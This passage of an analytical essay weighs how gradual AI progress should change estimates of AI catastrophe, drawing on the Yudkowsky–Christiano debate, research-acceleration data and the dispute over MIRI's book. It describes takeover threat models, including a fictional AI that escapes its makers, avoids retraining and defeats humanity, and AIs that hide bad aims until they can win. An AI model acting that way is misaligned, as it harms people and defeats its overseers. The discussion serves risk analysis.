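The contributions add up to 0.40, the person's initial estimate. If the person learns only that there will be no jump, the two remaining outcomes contribute 0.26 and have a total probability of 0.8, so the estimate falls to 0.325. This is the reassurance that the theorem requires. But if they learn that progress will be gradual, they have also ruled out a stall, and their estimate stays at 0.40.

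A homeowner in a hurricane's path is in a similar position. If the storm weakens before coming ashore, the homeowner escapes the worst case but also loses the hope that it would stay at sea.

The three-way case is consistent with the theorem. A jump would raise the person's estimate by 30 points with probability 0.2, and a stall would lower it by 20 points with probability 0.3, so the expected changes balance. Because a jump would alarm them, some other outcome has to reassure them, and here that outcome is a stall. With slightly different numbers, gradual progress should make them more worried. If they put P(D) after a stall at 0.1 instead of 0.2, their estimate starts at 0.37 and rises to 0.40 when they learn that progress will be gradual.

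The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) groups its scenarios similarly, by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. By 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks if progress slows, matches most people at most tasks if it continues, and outperforms experts at virtually all tasks if it takes off. The summary mentions severe risks from misaligned systems only for the take-off scenario, but the report also warns that AI could do significant harm without dramatic improvements in capability. It gives no probabilities, but a reader who supplied their own could easily remain about as worried as before if the middle scenario came about.

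People also use the word "gradual" for more than one of these outcomes. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, includes the argument that developers will build advanced AI step by step and can add guardrails at each stage, which is a reason to find a slow takeoff reassuring. Another argument it includes is that progress is narrow and gradual, with no visible path to sudden human-level AI, so catastrophe isn't a credible prospect. That argument rests mostly on the idea that AI may never reach takeoff without major new breakthroughs. Someone convinced by it should become more worried if AI keeps improving, even if it improves smoothly.

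A survey scenario labeled "slow" may not describe a stall. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the slowest of the survey's three scenarios for 2030 involves very advanced AI. It also notes that the survey asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match, then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how much weight an expert gave to a stall.

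That weight matters a great deal. Suppose someone gives a jump 0.5, gradual progress 0.48 and a stall 0.02, and keeps the earlier estimates of catastrophe for each outcome. Their probability of catastrophe starts at about 0.55, and learning that progress is gradual should lower it to 0.40. They can't justify staying at 0.55 by pointing out that AI might have stalled, because they thought a stall was very unlikely.

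It also matters when the person rules out a stall. In the original three-way case, first learning that AI won't stall should raise their estimate from 0.40 to 0.49, and later learning that there won't be a jump should lower it back to 0.40. Someone who ruled out a stall years ago should therefore have become more worried then. If they didn't, they can't now use the absence of a stall to cancel the reassurance from there being no jump.

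### How an estimate can coherently stay the same

Suppose someone would have raised their estimate after seeing a jump, but has watched AI improve gradually instead and still gives the same estimate as before. There are four possible explanations to check before accusing them of inconsistency.

- The gradual progress they saw may have said nothing about speed. If they expected a jump only once AI could do most AI research by itself, they may have thought the years before that would look much the same in either case. P(F) then stays where it was. Whether that is a fair reading of recent progress depends on the real likelihood ratio.
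- Their estimate may not have depended on speed. Someone who thinks nobody will learn to control superhuman AI in either three weeks or three years could set P(D|F) and P(D|S) both at 0.4. They would then have to be as unmoved by a fast takeoff as by a slow one, so this explanation isn't open to anyone who really would have raised their estimate because a jump showed that takeoff was fast.
- Other news may have cancelled the fall. In the worked example, it takes very little to bring the estimate back from 0.33 to 0.40. A single piece of bad news that is a third more probable if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't would be enough. The bad news might even be something about the gradual progress itself, as with the person who thought it would make people careless.
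- The fall may have belonged to another outcome, such as a stall. The person must have given that outcome real weight beforehand, and must have thought it safer than what happened.

If none of these holds, the person's numbers may have been inconsistent. Suppose the person in the worked example would have raised their estimate to 0.50 if they hadn't seen gradual progress, but stays at 0.40 after seeing it. Their average later estimate is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.50, or 0.44, so their estimate should have been 0.44 from the start.

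Or the numbers may have been too rough to test. Many people who say 40% would have been about as happy to say 35% or 45%, so a fall of seven points could easily leave their answer unchanged. For someone who began with P(F) at 0.95, the fall is only about two points, so an unchanged answer is no evidence that they ignored anything.

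## How much does gradual progress so far tell us about takeoff speed?

How much gradual progress should lower P(F), a person's probability of a fast takeoff, depends on how much more probable the last few years were under a slow takeoff than under a fast one. We need predictions made beforehand to compare the two, because afterwards either side can usually claim to have expected what happened. The best record of such predictions is an online conversation between Yudkowsky and Christiano in September 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

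### What each side predicted

Yudkowsky had long argued that a village idiot and Einstein are at almost the same point on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice and chimpanzees, although people tend to picture them at opposite ends. On this view, an AI climbing the scale should spend a long time below the village idiot and then pass Einstein very soon after reaching the idiot's level. Christiano disagreed, saying in 2021 that AI would probably move slowly through the human range on many tasks.

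Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world, so a small addition to a design can make it vastly more capable. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful. AI companies do try to make every system as useful as possible, so he expected systems just short of human level to be nearly as useful as the ones that reached it.

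Christiano predicted that coding assistants would start out poor and improve in small steps until they made programmers much faster, well before any catastrophe. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, would soon be worth under $10 million a year and would then double in value every year. He thought that once AI matched human output in some field, its impact would take about a year to double, rather than weeks.

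They disagreed most sharply about money. Christiano put spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year and expected it to reach something like trillions before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought permits and bureaucracy hold back most of the economy, so AI could attract that much money only by finding a niche that regulators couldn't close, as Bitcoin had. He expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. Christiano thought it very likely that output would grow by 10% in some year before then.

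Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to turn their disagreement about takeoff speed into a bet and mostly failed. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two. Christiano complained that someone this open to anything ought to be a little surprised each time the boring thing happened, and shouldn't claim later that events had proved him right. He had a point. If a gradualist gives steady progress next year an 80% chance, someone open to many outcomes gives it 40%, and progress is steady, that is two-to-one evidence for the gradualist's view, even though the other person never ruled it out.

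Yudkowsky and Christiano each thought recent progress supported his own view. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2, and said the years from 2015 to 2020 had been even less like Hanson's gradual picture than he himself had expected. Christiano answered that progress in Go looked abrupt because a large laboratory had taken over a problem from individual programmers. He didn't expect that to happen again in a field where companies were already spending heavily.

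### How those predictions have fared

Christiano's predictions about how AI would cross the range of human ability have held up better than Yudkowsky's. In 2021 the two couldn't agree on whether Codex was useful at all. Since then there have been five years of AI systems that beat most people at some tasks and lose to beginners at others. An AI that went from village idiot to Einstein in a few weeks would have skipped this period. Yudkowsky could reply, as he said at the time, that systems like GPT-3 combine a huge number of shallow skills, and that the deeper generality humans have might still arrive suddenly. But he also thought this deeper generality might well come before the shallow kind had much economic effect.

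Christiano was also right about investment, at least in direction. Yudkowsky's predictions about output have been more accurate so far. The world economy still grows far too slowly to double in four years, and it has not yet had the year of 10% growth that Christiano predicted.

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the strength of this evidence in a reply to an essay by Steven Byrnes, who defends something close to Yudkowsky's original picture. Greenblatt said that this picture makes almost no prediction about investment or about the economic effects of earlier AI systems, and that Yudkowsky at least had expected those effects to be small. The gradual view does predict massive investment. Since that happened, Greenblatt argued, people should move towards expecting a slower takeoff, but only by something like 2:1.

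That is as strong as the evidence in the earlier worked example, which lowered P(F) from 50% to 33%. Someone who started at 99% would fall only to 98%, and Greenblatt said the update makes little difference to anyone who was very confident.

His ratio also applies to a narrower claim than F. He had in mind a small team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips, whose system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. He gives that scenario a probability of about 3%. In 2021 Christiano gave 10% to 20% to the sort of world Yudkowsky imagined. Greenblatt himself expects a takeoff of six months to a few years, and the lower end of that range is fast by the definitions used here. A six-month takeoff inside a company with enormous data centres would also come after massive investment, so the investment is hardly evidence against that kind of fast takeoff.

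### Has anyone tested the fast part yet?

In a LessWrong discussion soon after OpenAI released o1 in 2024, a commenter on the other side argued that nobody had expected things to go fast until AI was good enough to do AI research and improve itself. The commenter found the earlier smoothness mildly surprising but thought it had little to do with the historical debate. The same commenter would have bet at 2:1 odds that Christiano's slow takeoff, with its four-year doubling of output, would not come true.

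Yudkowsky's side of the 2021 conversation partly supports this reply. He said then that his more confident claims were about what happens once AI has left "the metaphorical atmosphere", and that whatever happened, people would be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one. So the reply wasn't invented after the event. But it doesn't cover his doubts about trillions in investment, which were about the years before takeoff, and what has happened since counts against those doubts.

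Others in the LessWrong discussion thought the reply understated how much had changed. One commenter said it was now clear that AI would already matter a great deal in the world by the time self-improvement began. This commenter suspected that Yudkowsky and his allies had at least implicitly imagined less of this, because otherwise they and Christiano wouldn't have talked past each other so much. Another pointed out that a lot of AI research already depended on AI, mostly to generate training data.

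How much smooth years should count therefore depends on which kind of fast takeoff someone expected. Suppose Maria and Joel both gave fast takeoff a 50% chance, but Maria mostly expected an early jump that could come at any time, while Joel mostly expected a late speed-up after AI had taken over AI research. Suppose also that the chance of several smooth years was 25% given an early jump, and 80% given a late speed-up or a slow takeoff.

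| | Early jump | Late speed-up | Slow takeoff | P(F) after smooth years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Joel | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The years of smooth progress favour slow takeoff by about 2.2 to 1 for Maria, which is close to Greenblatt's ratio, but by less than 1.2 to 1 for Joel, so he can fairly say he has learned almost nothing about takeoff speed.

If Joel treats smooth progress so far as weak evidence because AI wasn't yet doing the research, he has to treat smooth progress as stronger evidence once AI is doing it. He should also be able to say roughly how much of the research AI must do before he would expect to see a difference.

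Automation can rise quite smoothly and still produce most of the acceleration in research near the end. One person in the discussion guessed that AI was already automating something closer to 20% of their work than 1%, and couldn't imagine a magical threshold between 99.99% and 100% where everything suddenly takes off. But a late acceleration doesn't require such a threshold. If AI does 20% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes only 1.25 times as fast, which would be hard to see on any graph of AI progress. At 50% it goes twice as fast, at 90% ten times, and at 99% a hundred times. This assumes that nothing else, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, becomes the bottleneck.

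### Could a new kind of AI still jump?

Byrnes sets smooth progress aside for a different reason. He thinks superintelligence will come from some other kind of AI, not from scaling up large language models (LLMs), the type behind ChatGPT. He estimates that more than 95% of people who work on AI safety see LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence, and that many of them treat a sudden takeoff by a small team as almost a joke. If he is right, smooth progress in LLMs is little evidence of how fast that other kind of AI will take off.

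Greenblatt agrees that this is possible. If AGI arrives before 2035, he thinks there is about a 65% chance that LLMs will have reached it, or at least full automation of AI research, mostly by scaling. But he says his expectation of gradual progress doesn't depend on that, because people usually build a bad version of a thing before a good one, and whoever first builds the new kind of AI will probably need a lot of computing power. He puts the chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of overall progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% before extreme superintelligence.

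Greenblatt also describes a route to a very fast takeoff that needs no new invention. He estimates that each tenfold increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, currently moves an AI up by about one standard deviation of human ability. Six standard deviations cover nearly everybody, so at that rate an AI would need a millionfold increase to cross the human range. But he can imagine the gain from each tenfold increase rising to between four and six standard deviations around the time of AGI. A single tenfold increase could then take an AI through most of the range in months, or perhaps weeks.

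A commenter on the 2021 debate thought that a really new idea seldom causes a sudden jump in progress, because its first version is often only slightly better than what people already have. Instead it changes the rate of progress, which makes extrapolation from the earlier trend unreliable. Christiano replied that in a big field the new method usually starts out worse than the old one, as solar power and early cars did. People start investing in it well before it catches up, and they can then estimate when it will overtake the old method. The commenter accepted that this might give a few years' warning, but wouldn't have been surprised if an important new technology appeared within a decade. On that view, smooth progress so far is decent evidence about the next year but much weaker evidence about the next ten.

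An AI that improves smoothly could still affect its users abruptly. As long as it makes mistakes, someone has to check its work, so the cost of a task gradually falls towards the cost of checking. Once the AI is reliable enough that nobody needs to check, the cost of checking disappears almost at once.

Another commenter in the discussion of Byrnes's essay suggested testing his view around 2030 to 2032, when growth in computing power will have to slow down because it will start to depend on building new chip factories. If LLMs haven't automated AI research by then, that would be strong evidence that progress needs a new kind of AI. Both sides could also be partly right if companies use LLMs at great expense to discover something far more efficient.

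### What has happened since AI began to do AI research

By late 2026 Joel's quiet period is ending. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of their tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeed at 79% of training-run monitoring tasks but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents in a day.

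Agents have begun to contribute to research in public as well. METR (2026) describes a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. By April, the organisers had credited AI agents with four recent contributions. Ideas from this contest do reach large models. For example, Kimi K2 was trained with Muon, an optimizer from the contest. It is hard to tell how original the agents' ideas were, because similar ones may have been in the models' training data. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, concluded in May that all the pieces were in place to automate the engineering side of AI development. He was still unsure whether AI could also supply creative new research ideas, but thought we should prepare for that possibility.

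None of this shows directly that AI is improving faster. In July, METR (2026) collected estimates of how much more productive AI makes researchers. People reported gains of around fourfold in Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model and around twofold in a METR survey, but Anthropic and METR both urged a lot of caution about these figures. Anthropic also said that Mythos had helped its staff merge eight times as much code, though more code does not necessarily mean more progress. In one Anthropic survey, four of the 18 people thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it.

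A better test is whether the speed-ups compound. In 2021 Christiano sketched a scenario in which AI doubles the speed of the whole field, doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the speed doubled once and then held steady, the cause could be ordinary.

So far, broad measures of capability fit the ordinary cause better. Epoch AI, a research group, fitted several curves to four measures of AI progress since 2023, including a hyperbola, the shape a runaway feedback loop would produce. Three of the measures had sped up, but a pair of straight lines fit them best, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capability, and their line was two to three times as steep.

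The pattern is similar for individual companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once. If AI agents had caused both changes, the industry might by now be moving four times as fast as before, and it isn't. Nobody credited agents with the 2024 change either, because they weren't good enough yet. So METR's finding that research progress at Anthropic had doubled may mostly reflect Anthropic getting large-scale reasoning training to work a year after OpenAI did. This is a good argument, but it can't rule out a feedback loop that has only just started, since the loop's first doubling would look the same as a one-off speedup. Todd similarly concluded in *Are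 the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress very much.

Then, in November, OpenAI published data that the reasoning explanation doesn't cover. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly the model predicts. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, tested 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same body of OpenAI's code. Their logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast. Reasoning training can't be the direct cause, because it comes later, in the reinforcement learning stage. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for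 pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage.

The recent speedup may again have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and a stockpile of unused computing power in quick succession. The Decoder quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing GPT-5.5 as the result of a two-year research effort, which is consistent with gw's account. If gw is right, some of the new speed is catching up, and the old trend looks flatter than it should because it includes the stalled years. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but treats it as the default explanation.

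According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indexes of capability, ECI and MCI, show no break matching the sudden improvement in loss. METR's researchers hypothesize that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. For now, the broader indexes are the better guide to takeoff, which is about what AI can do rather than how well it predicts text.

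A real acceleration in 2026 would still not be strong evidence for a fast takeoff, because gradualists predicted one too. In Christiano's slow takeoff, AI speeds up AI research for years before it overtakes people. The speed of the next doublings would distinguish fast takeoff from slow. If quick doublings were twice as probable under fast takeoff as under slow, seeing them would be enough to cancel all of Greenblatt's update.

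### Where "slower than expected" no longer holds

If "slower" means that AI is arriving later than people expected, the claim is out of date, though it was reasonable until quite recently. When GPT-5.5 came out, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, found progress surprisingly slow and expected big leaps. In November Pachocki himself published the loss data. METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. It first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or a bit more than tripled in a year. For models from 2024 and 2025, the doubling time is closer to three and a half months, which is about tenfold a year. In 2026 Kokotajlo, who already had one of the shorter timelines, moved his forecast for automated coding earlier. The few people who expected AGI by 2025 can still say that it is late.

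If "slower" means that no jump has come, the claim mostly holds, with the reasoning models as a partial exception. But this is evidence against fewer people's views than it seems. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicted that a self-improvement loop would begin within two to ten years and end in superintelligence, yet it said the project's model had no discontinuities. It compared such progress to Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Astral Codex Ten had made the same comparison in 2023 about a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. People with views like these never expected a jump, so its absence gives them no reason to change their minds.

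If "slower" refers to the time AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it, nobody has observed that period yet. The years since ChatGPT mostly cover the approach to human level. They show that AI can take a long time to reach that level across the board, but they give only indirect evidence about how fast it will improve afterward.

How good that indirect evidence is depends on why progress has been gradual. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", point out that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because each round of improvement needed more driving on real roads, and safety limited how fast that could grow. They expect similar limits wherever mistakes could do serious harm, and think AI's part in AI research will increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers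 learn to drive in a few months. It thinks self-driving took two decades because AI needs so much data to learn, and that better AI may need much less. Whatever kept past progress gradual will continue if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but if the AI Futures Project is right, it could disappear just when AI gets good at improving AI.

The two camps also disagree about what slow economic effects mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from its use across society, which spreads slowly. The AI Futures Project is more interested in a few users that can adopt AI quickly, above all AI companies. Regulators don't stop those companies from using their latest models for research, so slow adoption in hospitals and courts is very weak evidence of the pace inside AI companies.

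Every year in which AI improves a great deal while economic output stays near its old trend makes a fast takeoff, in Christiano's sense, more likely, because it leaves less time for the four-year doubling of output that a slow takeoff requires. Many people instead find the ordinary-looking economy reassuring and take it as a sign that takeoff will be slow.

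## When did an estimate never depend on takeoff speed?

A person's catastrophe estimate does not depend on takeoff speed if P(D|F) = P(D|S), meaning they would give the same probability of catastrophe whether they knew takeoff would be fast or slow. Evidence about speed, however strong, then can't change their overall estimate.

This kind of independence is symmetric. If speed is no evidence about catastrophe, fast takeoffs must be exactly as common among the futures that end in catastrophe as among all futures. Suppose someone thinks fast and slow takeoff are equally likely, puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.4, and expects four out of five catastrophes to begin with a fast takeoff. In 1,000 futures they expect 400 catastrophes, 320 of them among the 500 fast takeoffs and 80 among the 500 slow ones. Their estimate is therefore 0.64 given a fast takeoff and 0.16 given a slow one, even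 if they believe it doesn't depend on speed.

The definition concerns only the estimate, not the reasons behind it. Someone might say 0.4 for a fast takeoff because one AI would seize power, and 0.4 for a slow one because people would hand over control bit by bit. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, describes the second kind of future, in which developers align each human-level system almost perfectly and people still end up powerless, with no idea what is going on. Each argument applies to only one speed, but the estimate is the same at both. Two unrelated arguments are unlikely to give exactly the same number, though, so anyone who claims they do should be able to defend each number separately.

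### Three tests

The best evidence that someone's estimate never depended on takeoff speed is what they wrote before they knew how progress would go. If they wrote in 2015 that a three-year takeoff would be as hopeless as a three-week one, they have nothing to revise after ten years of gradual progress. If they wrote at length about sudden jumps and never discussed a gradual takeoff, it is harder to tell. They may have thought a gradual takeoff just as deadly, or too unlikely to discuss. If they thought it too unlikely, they should now be paying attention to it.

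People also sometimes discover that an argument works without a premise they used to rely on. There is nothing wrong with that, but if the premise was fast takeoff, they have learned that slow takeoff is more dangerous than they thought, and their overall risk estimate should rise. Suppose someone who gave fast takeoff a 50% probability put the risk at 0.9 if takeoff was fast and 0.6 if it was slow, for an overall estimate of 0.75. If they then became convinced that a slow takeoff was just as dangerous as a fast one, their overall estimate should have risen to 0.9. If it stayed at 0.75, they haven't explained why.

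Another test is to ask whether they would have raised their estimate on seeing a fast takeoff. This is hypothetical until there is news that suggests one, and recently there has been some. Someone who didn't change their estimate during years of smooth progress, but was alarmed by OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration in pretraining loss because it pointed to a fast takeoff, was treating speed as evidence. The test works badly on people whose estimates are already very high. Someone at 97% can go up by only three points, so it is more informative to ask whether a fast takeoff would cut their estimated chance of survival from 3% to 1%.

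The last test is to write the argument out in steps, delete speed from each one, and see what still follows. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) is a good text to try this on. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, and its research leaders put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% unless governments respond aggressively. Their argument has four main steps:

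1. AI won't stop at human level.
2. Superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals.
3. They will very likely be the wrong goals.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

In the first step, MIRI expects human-level AI to lead to superintelligence "quickly". If the transition is slow instead, superintelligence still arrives. The second step doesn't depend on speed, because MIRI argues there that solving long, difficult problems takes the same persistence as pursuing a goal.

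The third step is somewhat weaker in a slow takeoff. Engineers grow AI systems through training and can't reliably put particular goals into them, and that part of the step is true at any speed. But MIRI adds that many alignment problems won't show up in weaker systems, so developers will have to solve them on the first critical try "with little time to iterate". If developers have more time, this part of the argument depends on whether weaker systems really won't show these problems. MIRI may be correct that they won't, but researchers with years to look for early versions of a problem are more likely to find some. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, said this passage does not apply to a slow takeoff. He also thought years of human-level AI might give people better defences by the time superintelligence arrived, which would weaken the fourth step a little.

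One of the document's editors was about 70% confident that most of its points also hold for slow takeoffs, but hadn't been checking for this while editing. The editor asked whether having nearly human-level AI for three years would really change the conclusion. A critic answered that it would make AI takeover look about three times less likely.

### What the defence costs

Someone who says their estimate never depended on speed can't consistently cite fast takeoff as a reason for more alarm. They can still say that a fast takeoff would bring catastrophe sooner, which is a claim about the date. But they can't add that governments would have no time to intervene, because that would make catastrophe more likely under a fast takeoff than under a slow one. For the same reason, they can't expect much benefit from slowing a takeoff from a few weeks to a few years.

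Someone who says their estimate never depended on takeoff speed may mean only that speed doesn't matter within some range. In an argument about Yudkowsky's early writings, one of his defenders said that a takeoff lasting between one week and ten years was a core premise of the classic case for AI risk, but that the difference between a week and a year was not very relevant. The defender also thought the situation would look very different if AI spent five or more years in the human range, though hardly anybody expected that. So this person's P(D|S) depends on what "slow" means. They can call their estimate nearly independent of speed if "slow" means a takeoff of 18 months, but not if it means eight years.

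How worried this person should be also depends on when we start counting AI's time in the human range. If the past five years of uneven AI count, they should be a good deal less worried than before. But if we start counting only when AI matches people at nearly everything, that time has barely begun.

### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2025 people argued publicly about whether the best-known case for near-certain doom depended on takeoff speed. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, had argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that their argument needed a fast takeoff and that they had barely argued for one. She counted two sentences about it in the introduction.

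Collier thought they needed fast takeoff most for the premise that humanity gets only one chance to align a superintelligence. Engineers rarely solve hard problems without learning from failures, so if there is only one chance, they will probably fail. But she thought this premise assumed that present AI systems are too different from superintelligence to teach us anything about it. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly quick, she expected people to get more than one chance. Yudkowsky had seen an earlier version of her essay and replied that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. Collier disagreed because she couldn't see how he could be so certain of doom without a radical break between earlier systems and superintelligence.

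In his reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), Max Harms of MIRI more or less applied the deletion test. He took a list of the book's central points from another review and looked for any that required "foom", meaning sudden, runaway self-improvement. The first four were that superintelligence is possible and will eventually come, that AI minds are alien and nobody knows how to give them reliable values, that training an AI to be nice won't work, and that nearly any AI will want power. Harms thought none of the four depended on takeoff speed. He allowed that people might learn to align AI given enough time, which would make their present ignorance matter less, but said AI minds would still be alien and opaque.

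The fifth point was the one-shot premise. Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid spotted so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers have learned a lot from building earlier spacecraft, but they can't try again after a failure that kills everyone. On this view, there is one shot because the mistake is irreversible, whether or not the final system resembles earlier ones.

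Harms also said that one of the most useful things he got from the book was seeing how little the core argument relied on foom. If he had previously thought a slow takeoff was much safer, reading the book should have made him more worried.

In her reply, Collier accepted that "foom" was the most extreme way to put her claim and wasn't accurate, but she still thought the book's argument needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it. She would have agreed with a book arguing that the chance of death was unacceptably high. She said there is a strong argument that gradual progress might make people safe, though not that it does, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had set out to show that nothing anyone now plans could work.

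Some of the argument was about a story in the book, in which Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI called Sable. Its makers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to escape and eventually defeats humanity. Harms pointed out that Sable can't improve itself much until after people have lost control, and that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way to show that the danger doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Collier still saw it as a story about an AI that wakes up one night with new abilities and desires. A commenter objected that Sable's makers had combined three technical advances in one training run, much as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that earlier models in the story had already thought about avoiding retraining. When Collier answered that none of those models could deliberately rewrite itself to reason better, the commenter agreed that this ability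 was new.

The story can't show whether the estimate depends on takeoff speed. It describes a plausible catastrophe without an intelligence explosion, so it shows that P(D|S), the probability of catastrophe given a slow takeoff, is above zero, but Collier never doubted that. To show independence, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to argue that catastrophe is as likely in a slow takeoff as in a fast one.

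### Does having one shot require a sudden jump?

Several other readers shared Collier's suspicion. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects complaints from the philosopher William MacAskill, the blogger Scott Alexander, the computer scientist Boaz Barak and Shlegeris. Barak thought Yudkowsky and Soares implicitly assumed a sharp threshold between AI that is superintelligent and AI that isn't. Alexander thought they imagined one AI going from harmless to terrifying before anyone noticed. He said he had argued with them about it and still didn't understand why they expected this.

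One answer is that a smooth increase in ability can have a sudden effect. Rob Bensinger of MIRI imagines a ruler who says his general can never stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but one day it is big enough to win, and tests done when the general would have lost may not predict what he will do then. A commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* made a similar point about detecting deception. If earlier AIs were already hiding bad aims, the first AI that can win will put every detection method to a final test at once, even if it is only slightly more capable than the one before.

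Yudkowsky made the same argument to Shlegeris using an analogy about dragons. A city that raises a dragon will eventually have one big enough to burn it down, and everything the citizens know about handling dragons will come from smaller ones. They have to get the step from smaller dragons to that one right whether it grows up in a day or a decade, and raising a hundred dragons instead of one doesn't help.

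So the one-shot premise doesn't seem to require a fast takeoff, as long as there is a point after which people can't recover from a mistake. Matthew Barnett, commenting under Harms's essay, denied that such a point exists. He expects AI systems to gradually take on more responsibility over many years, without any single system taking over. He thinks no release has to be perfect, because developers can fix each version's faults in the next. He compared this to a world in which genetic engineering makes each generation slightly more able than the last, and enhanced people gradually come to hold most of the power without a coup. Another commenter replied that the point of no return could come long before AI visibly runs the world, and that nothing would alert people when they passed it. If that is right, people would have a limited time to correct mistakes even in a slow takeoff, and wouldn't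 know when it ended.

As MacAskill noted in his review, Christiano had already distinguished two claims: that we get only one critical try, and that we can't learn anything beforehand. Christiano accepted the first, rejected the second, and thought Yudkowsky often moved between them. Collier was too quick to say that continuous progress gives people more than one shot, because Harms's asteroid allows only one. But having one shot doesn't imply near-certain doom, since engineers have landed spacecraft on the first attempt after a lot of practice on the ground.

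Speed matters again for how well the practice carries over. Shlegeris agreed that nobody can remove all risk from the last step, but he thought Yudkowsky needed to show that it would probably fail. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. He distinguished the level of ability at which AIs start wanting to kill people from the level at which they are so much better than people at everything that they could. If AIs reach the first level much earlier, researchers can study murderous AIs that are too weak to win, and test ways of changing them. If AIs reach it much later, researchers can get help from AIs that are more capable than they are and don't want to harm them. Researchers are in the worst position if AIs reach both levels at about the same time.

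The time between reaching the two levels depends on takeoff speed. Suppose one level requires four times the capability of the other. If capability doubles every month, researchers have two months between them, and if it doubles every year, they have two years.

Yudkowsky replied that people would waste the time. He imagined two dozen things changing between the safe period and the dangerous one. Careful people would notice early signs of twelve, then search for and find six more. The remaining six would surprise everyone, a third of the solutions would fail, and everyone would die. He added that no real society would be nearly this careful. Shlegeris didn't see why so many things would change at once if progress was gradual.

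Even on a view like Yudkowsky's, speed should make some difference. Suppose there are six surprises, each with a one in three chance of wrecking the effort. The chance of getting through all six is about 9%. If a slower takeoff let researchers catch three of them in advance, the chance would rise to about 30%. To keep the two conditional estimates equal, Yudkowsky would have to say that extra years wouldn't expose any of the surprises that matter.

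### Can anyone be sure that present work is insufficient?

MIRI's defenders say that MIRI considers present research insufficient for superintelligence, not irrelevant to it, and that critics have misread this. Harms, imagining what Yudkowsky would say, wrote that even ten years of smooth progress wouldn't save us, because people can work on a problem this hard for a long time without getting close to solving it.

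MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident of this. The work in question includes research done with the help of nearly human-level AI, perhaps in extra time that people gain by controlling untrustworthy systems or making deals with them. In his review he described this as a chain in which people align a slightly weaker AI, then work with it to align the next one, and so on. He said he wasn't seeing the case that none of this would be enough. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at between 1% and 10%.

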